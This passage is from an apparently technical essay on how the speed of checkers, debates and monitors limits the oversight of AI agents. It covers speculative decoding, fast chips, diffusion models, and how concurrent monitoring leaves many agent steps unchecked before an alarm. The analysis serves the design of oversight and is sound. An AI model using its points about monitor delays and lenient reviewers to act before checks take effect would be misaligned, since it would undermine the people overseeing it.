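where q is the chance that the guess is right, m the time by which the guess comes before the large model's decision, and u the time the command takes. Suppose the large model needs 7.5 seconds, the small one guesses after 1 second and is right half the time, and the command is a 30-second test. The saving is 0.5 × 6.5 = 3.25 seconds out of 37.5, or about 9 percent. Each wrong guess runs a command that the agent never chose, so these commands need checks of their own.

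Guessing the verdict of a check is more promising for oversight, because the verdict is nearly always "allow". OpenAI's Auto-review allowed 713 of the 720 reviewed actions in the sample. The system can run the action in a copy of the working environment, let the agent continue there, and make the changes permanent once the check approves them. OpenAI's Agents SDK already does something similar when it starts an agent before the check on the user's input has finished, though by default it doesn't hold back the effects of the agent's actions until then.

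In the earlier example, an agent takes 300 actions, and a two-second check wrongly blocks 1 percent of them. The checks added 10.5 minutes when the agent had to wait for each result. If each check runs while the agent is writing its next step, only the three false alarms and the last check add noticeable delay. Each false alarm adds about 9.5 seconds, for the discarded work and another attempt, so the total is about half a minute. If 30 of the actions are irreversible and have to wait for their checks to finish, the total rises to about a minute and a half. These figures leave out the time needed to make and discard copies.

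Asadulaev tested guessing and checking on a small scale. Each of two models drafted separate fields of a data record in parallel, then checked the whole draft in one pass and corrected any errors. All 36 outputs were identical to those from ordinary sequential writing. The method reduced the number of passes by factors of 1.80 and 1.42 for the two models, but it saved no time on the laptop because each parallel pass took longer. Speculative decoding applies the same principle to single tokens.

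Speculation suits only reversible steps, because discarding the work has to undo everything the step did. Even a command that only reads can be irreversible. For example, requesting a web address that contains a customer's password reveals the password. Before taking an irreversible step, the system has to wait for the verdicts on that step and all earlier ones.

### What a flattened debate loses

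The simplest way to make debate faster is to remove the turns. Several critics read the answer at the same time, each writes one critique, and the critics vote or a judge decides. With the lengths and speeds from the earlier debate example, the times and output prices are:

| Arrangement | Time | Price of the output |
|---|---|---|
| Three rounds in turn, then a verdict | 32.25 s | 9.2 cents |
| One critique, then a verdict | 11 s | 3.2 cents |
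| Nine critiques at once, then a verdict | 11 s | 12.8 cents |
| Nine critiques at once, then a count of votes | 4.25 s | 10.8 cents |

The vote is fastest, but it loses the main advantage of having many critics. Suppose each of the nine critics independently has a 30 percent chance of finding a subtle flaw in an answer. There is a 96 percent chance that at least one finds it, but only a 10 percent chance that a majority does. Rejecting the answer after any objection would catch more flaws, but if each critic also wrongly objects to 5 percent of sound answers, again independently, this rule would reject 37 percent of them. Someone has to read the objections and decide which are valid, and this dependent step is worth the 6.75 seconds it takes.

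When critics run in parallel, nobody answers them, even if there is a judge. In the vacation example, the objection about the passport looks decisive until Bob mentions the two-week service. Independent critics also can't follow up on an evasive reply, or narrow a dispute step by step to the one claim a judge can test. In Irving and colleagues' analogy, an answer followed by nine critiques is still only two statements deep, because all nine critiques belong to the same turn.

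How much the lack of rebuttals matters depends on the question. Elasky and colleagues found no measurable loss when they removed rebuttals on programming and logic problems, where a good objection is often easy to confirm. Their critic read the answer before objecting, so parallel critics should also start only after the answer is written. Where a false objection can sound as convincing as a true one, a developer could let the answer's author reply once to all the critics together. This adds 4.25 seconds, far less than another full debate.

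## Faster decoding

An author's reply to the critics takes 4.25 seconds, including 3.75 seconds to write 300 tokens at 80 tokens per second. Faster decoding reduces the writing time without removing the reply. An operator can get more tokens from each pass through the model, run each pass on faster chips, or use a diffusion model, which works on many tokens at once.

### Speculative decoding

A large model needs five passes to write five tokens but only one to check them. Speculative decoding exploits this by having a small, fast draft model write the next few tokens, which the large target model then checks in a single pass.

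The system goes through the drafted tokens from left to right. If the target model gives a token probability p and the draft model gives it probability d, the system accepts the token with probability

min(1, p/d)

At the first rejection, it discards the rest of the draft and samples a replacement token with probability proportional to max(p − d, 0). *Self-Speculation for Faster Reasoning Models* (2026) explains that the output then has exactly the target model's distribution, however poor the draft model is.

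Suppose a checker is about to write its verdict. The target model would write "allow" with probability 0.7 and "block" with probability 0.3, while the more lenient draft model has probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The draft model proposes "allow" 90 percent of the time and the system accepts 0.7/0.9 of these proposals, so 70 percent of verdicts are an accepted "allow". Another 10 percent are a drafted "block", which the system always accepts. In the remaining 20 percent, the system rejects "allow" and replaces it with "block", the only alternative. The final probabilities match the target model's, so the draft model's leniency slows decoding somewhat but doesn't make the checker more lenient.

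The gain depends on how often the system accepts a drafted token. *Component-Aware Self-Speculative Decoding in Hybrid Language Models* (2026) gives the standard estimate. If each token has a chance α of acceptance and the draft model writes k tokens per round, the expected number of tokens per round is

(1 − α^(k+1)) / (1 − α)

With α = 0.8 and k = 4, a round produces 3.36 tokens on average, including one that the target model supplies itself. If drafting one token takes 5 percent as long as a pass of the target model, the round takes as long as 1 + 4 × 0.05 = 1.2 passes, and the speed-up is 3.36 / 1.2 = 2.8. The table gives the speed-up for other values.

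| Chance of acceptance | 4 drafted tokens | 8 drafted tokens | 16 drafted tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| 0.8 | 2.8 | 3.1 | 2.7 |
| 0.9 | 3.4 | 4.4 | 4.6 |

Even if drafting took no time or computation and drafts could be any length, each pass would yield only 1/(1 − α) tokens, or five at α = 0.8. The estimate also measures arithmetic rather than time, and it assumes the chip has spare capacity. Checking five tokens for one user takes about as much arithmetic as writing one token for each of five users, so an operator who already runs large batches has less to gain.

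An ordinary draft model still writes its tokens one after another. *ReAnchor* (2026) uses a diffusion model to draft a whole block at once. On mathematics and programming tests, the target model often accepted all 16 tokens in a block, which suggests that longer blocks could help on easy stretches of text.

Further speedups may reduce fidelity to the target model. According to *Revisiting Lossy Verification in Speculative Decoding* (2026), exact methods are approaching their theoretical limits, and some researchers now relax the acceptance rule to go faster. This is risky for an overseer. In the example above, accepting every drafted token would raise the share of "allow" verdicts from 70 to 90 percent.

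In practice, exact methods appear to preserve the model's output distribution. *Lossless but Not Free* (2026) compared about 9,200 tokens generated by an exact method with about as many from ordinary decoding, all on consumer hardware, and found no detectable difference in distribution. But processing tokens in batches of five instead of singly shifted the model's internal scores slightly, enough to change its first choice when two tokens were nearly tied. A borderline verdict could therefore flip, though ordinary batching would have the same effect.

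### Chips with the weights in fast memory

Conventional AI chips keep a model's weights in separate memory and reload them for every decoding step. The American company Cerebras makes processors the size of a silicon wafer, each with 44 gigabytes of SRAM, a very fast on-chip memory. *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast with OpenAI* (Er, 2026) describes how the weights stay in SRAM while tokens pass through layers spread over several wafers. NVIDIA's Groq 3 LPX uses the same principle with many small chips.

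| Model | Hardware | Tokens per second | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | Groq 3 LPX | 3,431 | Measured, one request at a time |
| GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark | Cerebras | Over 1,000 | Reported at launch |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Cerebras | Up to 750 | Seller's maximum |
| GPT-6 Astra | NVIDIA Blackwell | Roughly 360 | Estimated from seller's maximum |

The fastest figure is the hardest to compare because, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026), Artificial Analysis measured it on a private service that handled one request at a time. The next-fastest service, at 870 tokens per second, was shared with other customers. Gemma 4 31B is also a small model, needing about 62 Groq chips at one byte per weight because each chip holds only about 500 megabytes. A large sparse model would need more than a thousand.

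The newsletter article *Cerebras* notes that Codex-Spark is a lightweight coding model, but wafer-sized chips can also serve GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model. Memory is still scarce. Tom's Hardware's other *Hot Chips 2026* article (2026) reports that Cerebras has no room left on the wafer and plans to stack more memory on top of it two generations from now. Each user's cache also takes up memory, which matters for a monitor that reads an agent's long log.

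Harris (2026), in *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast*, estimates that the fast service for GPT-6 Astra reaches up to eight times the standard speed, which was about 45 tokens per second. The service runs on NVIDIA's general-purpose Blackwell chips, so large gains don't always require special hardware.

Faster decoding does not speed up whole tasks by the same factor. OpenAI's *Stay updated on Ultrafast mode* lists GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras at up to 14 times the standard decoding speed. On GDP-Val, a set of office tasks, Er reports that the same model finished 5.6 times faster. If decoding was 14 times faster throughout, Amdahl's formula implies that it took about 88 percent of the original time. The other 12 percent, which did not get faster, would then take up almost two thirds of the shorter run. Cerebras ran this comparison itself, but it had no reason to understate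 the gain.

### Diffusion language models

A diffusion language model starts with a rough version of a text and improves many tokens at once over several passes. It is fast if it needs far fewer passes than there are tokens. The start-up Inception sells Mercury, the best-known series of these models. Celeris, a competitor, released its first model in July 2026.

| Model | Tokens per second | Capability as the maker reports it |
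|---|---|---|
| Mercury 2 | 1,009 | 74 on GPQA Diamond |
| Mercury 2.5 | 1,107 | Comparable to GPT-5.6 Luna at low effort |
| Celeris-1 | 1,664 | 75.9 on MMLU-Pro, against 63.7 for Mercury 2 |
| Mercury 3 | 1,068 | Above GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 on a range of tests |

MMLU-Pro is a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. The companies reported the speeds themselves, and their figures conflict. Celeris (2026) describes its model as more than five times as fast as Mercury 2, but the ratio is only about 1.6 if we use Inception's figure for Mercury 2. The companies probably measured under different conditions.

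Faster decoding can shorten waiting time considerably. The Decoder's *Inception launches Mercury 2, the first diffusion-based language reasoning model* reports that Mercury 2 takes 1.7 seconds to complete a response, while Google's Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning takes 14.4 seconds. But Gemini scored 90 to Mercury 2's 74 on science questions, and 80 to 53 on a test of agents that use tools.

Newer models have narrowed that gap. Inception's *Introducing Mercury 2.5* reports a 40 percent gain in intelligence over Mercury 2, and Inception's *Diffusion at Scale* describes Mercury 3, released in October 2026, as more than 40 times the size of the first Mercury and just as fast. But Inception compared its models with small ones that other companies sell for their speed. A developer who needs the strongest available overseer can't yet use a diffusion model.

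### What extra denoising steps can't do

A standard Transformer carries out a long chain of reasoning by writing tokens, because each token adds another pass through the model. Liu and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a diffusion model gets almost none of this benefit, even though it also makes many passes.

The paper's theorem uses TC⁰, the class of problems that can be solved by circuits of polynomial width whose depth stays the same however large the problem gets. One pass through a standard Transformer can solve only problems in this class. According to the theorem, any problem that a diffusion model built on such a network can solve with high probability is also in TC⁰, even if the model takes unlimited denoising steps. If TC is smaller than P, as is usually assumed, inherently serial problems are outside TC⁰, so the model can't solve them in general.

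The proof starts from a known bound on how far the model's output distribution is from the correct one after T steps:

error ≤ c · ( d·(log T)³/T + ε·√(log T) )

Here c is a constant, and d is the dimension of the set of correct solutions, roughly the number of independent ways in which a solution can vary. At each step the network estimates which way to move the noisy text, and ε is its average error. If d does not grow with the size of the problem and ε is small enough, some fixed number of steps brings the total error below one half for problems of any size. If 300 steps are enough, then a million steps can't solve any problem that 300 couldn't, because 300 passes through a network of constant depth still have constant depth.

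Another stage of the proof removes the randomness. Many copies of the model run in parallel and their outputs are combined by majority vote. For each input length, the proof shows that some fixed choice of random seeds makes the vote correct on every input. It doesn't give a quick way to find those seeds, so strictly the result places the problem in a "non-uniform" version of TC⁰.

Liu and colleagues also cite experiments in which extra steps soon stopped helping. In one, a text model did about as well with 32 steps as with 1,024.

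The theorem's assumptions probably don't hold for models such as Mercury 2 that write out their reasoning. Longer reasoning can usually vary in more ways, so d probably grows with the size of the problem. If d grows faster than every fixed power of the logarithm of that size, the theorem no longer applies. Liu and colleagues add that the model might still be unable to solve serial problems, but their argument would no longer show this.

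The assumption of a small ε may also fail. If a calculation has 1,000 dependent lines and only one correct version, an accurate network starting from pure noise would have to point towards the correct last line immediately. A shallow network can't do this, so it would violate the assumption. The model might still succeed by settling the first lines and using them to work out the next. The theorem doesn't rule this out, but the number of passes would then grow with the length of the calculation, and the model would lose much of its speed advantage.

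Even without these assumptions, a model that writes 1,000 tokens in 50 passes performs at most a twentieth of the sequential computation that the same network would perform writing them one at a time. Speculative decoding avoids this loss because its output has the same distribution as text that the large model writes token by token.

The loss may not matter for many judgements. Mercury 2 scored 91 on AIME, a mathematics competition, compared with 78 for Gemini 3 Flash. Those problems have a limited size, whereas the theorem is about problems that can grow indefinitely. The theorem is more relevant to an overseer that has to trace a long chain of consequences than to one that looks for a forbidden topic.

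### Three rounds at 1,000 tokens per second

In the earlier three-round debate, each speech had 300 tokens, the verdict had 500, and every call waited 0.5 seconds for its first token. At 1,000 tokens per second,

one speech = 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8 seconds

verdict = 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 second

three rounds in turn = 6 × 0.8 + 1 = 5.8 seconds

| Tokens per second | Three rounds and a verdict | Share spent waiting for first tokens | One critique and a verdict |
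|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 32.25 s | 11% | 11 s |
| 360 | 9.9 s | 35% | 3.2 s |
| 750 | 6.6 s | 53% | 2.1 s |
| 1,000 | 5.8 s | 60% | 1.8 s |
| No limit | 3.5 s | 100% | 1 s |

Decoding is 12.5 times faster than in the original example, but the debate is only 5.6 times faster because the seven waits for a first token take 3.5 seconds at any decoding speed. Halving that time would now save more than doubling the decoding speed again.

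Reading the prompt is part of that wait. If the debaters and judge had to read a 50,000-token document on every call, the time to first token would rise to about 1.2 seconds and the debate would take 10.7 seconds. Caching the document would avoid much of the repeated reading.

The rest is overhead from the network and the service. OpenAI has reduced it for agents by keeping one connection open across many calls, and InfoQ's *OpenAI Introduces Websocket-Based Execution Mode to Reduce Latency in Agentic Workflows* (2026) reports that this cut latency by up to 40 percent in early use. According to Developments Today's *Why Faster Agent Loops Matter*, OpenAI also sped up some of its safety checks as part of the same work. Every call had to wait for those checks.

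Much of a system's latency can remain even when the model is fast. In a smart-glasses product using Mercury 3, the median response took 2.2 seconds. Generation took about 0.9 seconds of that and search about 0.08, so more than a second came from other sources.

At 1,000 tokens per second, a debate is fast enough for typed chat if the main model is equally fast. A 600-token reply takes 1.1 seconds, and the user sees the debated version after 6.9 seconds, within the ten-second limit. If the main model writes at 80 tokens per second, the reply alone takes 8 seconds and the total rises to 13.8 seconds. Running the debate at GPT-6 Astra's estimated 360 tokens per second would also be too slow, since the debate alone would take nearly ten seconds.

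Spoken conversation tolerates less delay. A voice system that already takes 1.5 seconds to respond would start speaking after 7.3 seconds if it ran a full debate first, or after 3.3 seconds with one critique and a verdict. The shorter delay is under the four-second limit but above the preferred two seconds.

For an agent that takes 300 steps, a debate before each step would add 29 minutes instead of 2 hours and 40 minutes. That is still far above a five-minute budget. A single checker that writes 500 tokens of reasoning before its verdict would add exactly five minutes, so a reasoned verdict on every action would now fit the budget.

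Faster decoding would also make the 106-call tree of sub-questions quick enough for typed chat, because its seven consecutive calls would take about 6 seconds instead of 35. Price would then be the main obstacle, since the tree's output would cost $1.53 even at the standard price in the earlier example.

### When the agent speeds up too

These gains assume that the time limits set by people or tasks stay the same while the overseer gets faster. That is reasonable when a person sets the limit. Callers won't become less patient with a two-second silence because chips have improved, so every second saved brings a check closer to being usable.

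When an overseer has to keep pace with an agent, faster chips speed up both, so a check can take up the same share of the run as before, or a larger one. Suppose that at each step the agent and the checker each read 50,000 tokens and wait 1.2 seconds for the first token, and the agent then writes 500 tokens. The debate's prompts are still shorter.

| Check before each step | Added time at 80 tokens per second | Added time at 1,000 tokens per second |
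|---|---|---|
| One-word verdict | 16% | 71% |
| 500-token verdict | 100% | 100% |
| Three-round debate | 430% | 340% |

The one-word check, the fastest kind, takes 1.2 seconds in both cases, but the agent's step shrinks from about 7.5 seconds to 1.7. The check therefore adds about 70% to the time of each step, up from 16%. Total time still falls, from about 43 minutes to 15 for 300 checked steps.

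How much the agent speeds up depends on its tools. If each step includes a 30-second test, faster decoding shortens the step only from 37.5 to 31.7 seconds. The 500-token check falls from 7.5 seconds to 1.7, or from 20 percent of the agent's step time to about 5 percent. Slow tools therefore favour the overseer, unless the overseer has to run tests too.

Agents may also use the time they save to do more. One of NVIDIA's selling points for Groq 3 LPX is that faster generation gives agents more time to inspect files, call tools and verify results (NVIDIA, 2026). Inception expects agents on Mercury 3 to try more approaches before answering. An agent that keeps working for the original 37 minutes could take about 1,300 steps instead of 300. A one-second check on each step would add 22 minutes instead of five.

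A concurrent check has a related problem, because its delay determines how many steps the agent takes before an alarm. If a person takes three minutes to respond, the agent takes 24 steps at the old speed and about 106 at the new one. OpenAI's planned 30-minute interval between reviews would allow more than 1,000 steps instead of 240. The monitor's decoding speed barely affects either figure. To keep the number of unchecked steps the same, a developer would have to schedule reviews by steps instead of minutes, or make the agent wait after a set number of steps.

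A developer can also run only the overseer on the faster hardware. Suppose GPT-5.6 Sol works as an agent at its standard speed, roughly 54 tokens per second, and a second copy checks each step at 750. If each writes 500 tokens per step, the agent takes about 10.5 seconds and the checker 1.9, so the check adds 18 percent to the time instead of doubling it. If the verdicts are short, this costs little more than running both at standard speed. However, the developer must forgo a faster agent, and OpenAI names developer agents among the intended uses of its Ultrafast service.

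In some work, an opponent determines how quickly an agent must act. Er recommends the service to security teams facing a cyberattack, and OpenAI uses it to respond to incidents in its own systems. An attacker with a faster agent leaves less time for the response and any check on it, so a developer can't preserve the latency budget by slowing the defending agent.

### Faster but weaker overseers

Running the same model on faster chips does not necessarily make its judgement worse, but switching to a smaller model or a diffusion model might. Whether the switch is worthwhile depends on what harm the stronger, slower overseer could have prevented in time.

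Suppose a strong reviewer catches 90 percent of harmful actions but is so slow that it can only review them after they happen. A weaker reviewer catches 70 percent and is fast enough to block them beforehand. If 100 harmful actions are irreversible, the weaker reviewer stops 70 and the stronger one stops none. If all 100 are reversible, the stronger reviewer is better, because it catches 90 that someone can then undo. A developer can use both, with the weaker one blocking actions and the stronger one checking again afterwards. But if the stronger reviewer is already fast enough to block, replacing it with the weaker one lets 20 more harmful actions through, and the only benefit is faster review.

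The weaker reviewer's false alarms also add delay. If it wrongly stops 5 percent of 300 harmless actions and each stop takes ten minutes of a person's time, the run loses two and a half hours, far more than faster decoding saved.

Spending the saved time on more oversight may not make up for weaker judgement. Mercury 2 could give eight answers in the time Gemini 3 Flash takes to give one, but copies of the same model tend to repeat its mistakes. Extra debate may not help either, since it did not help the smallest judge in Elasky and colleagues' experiments.
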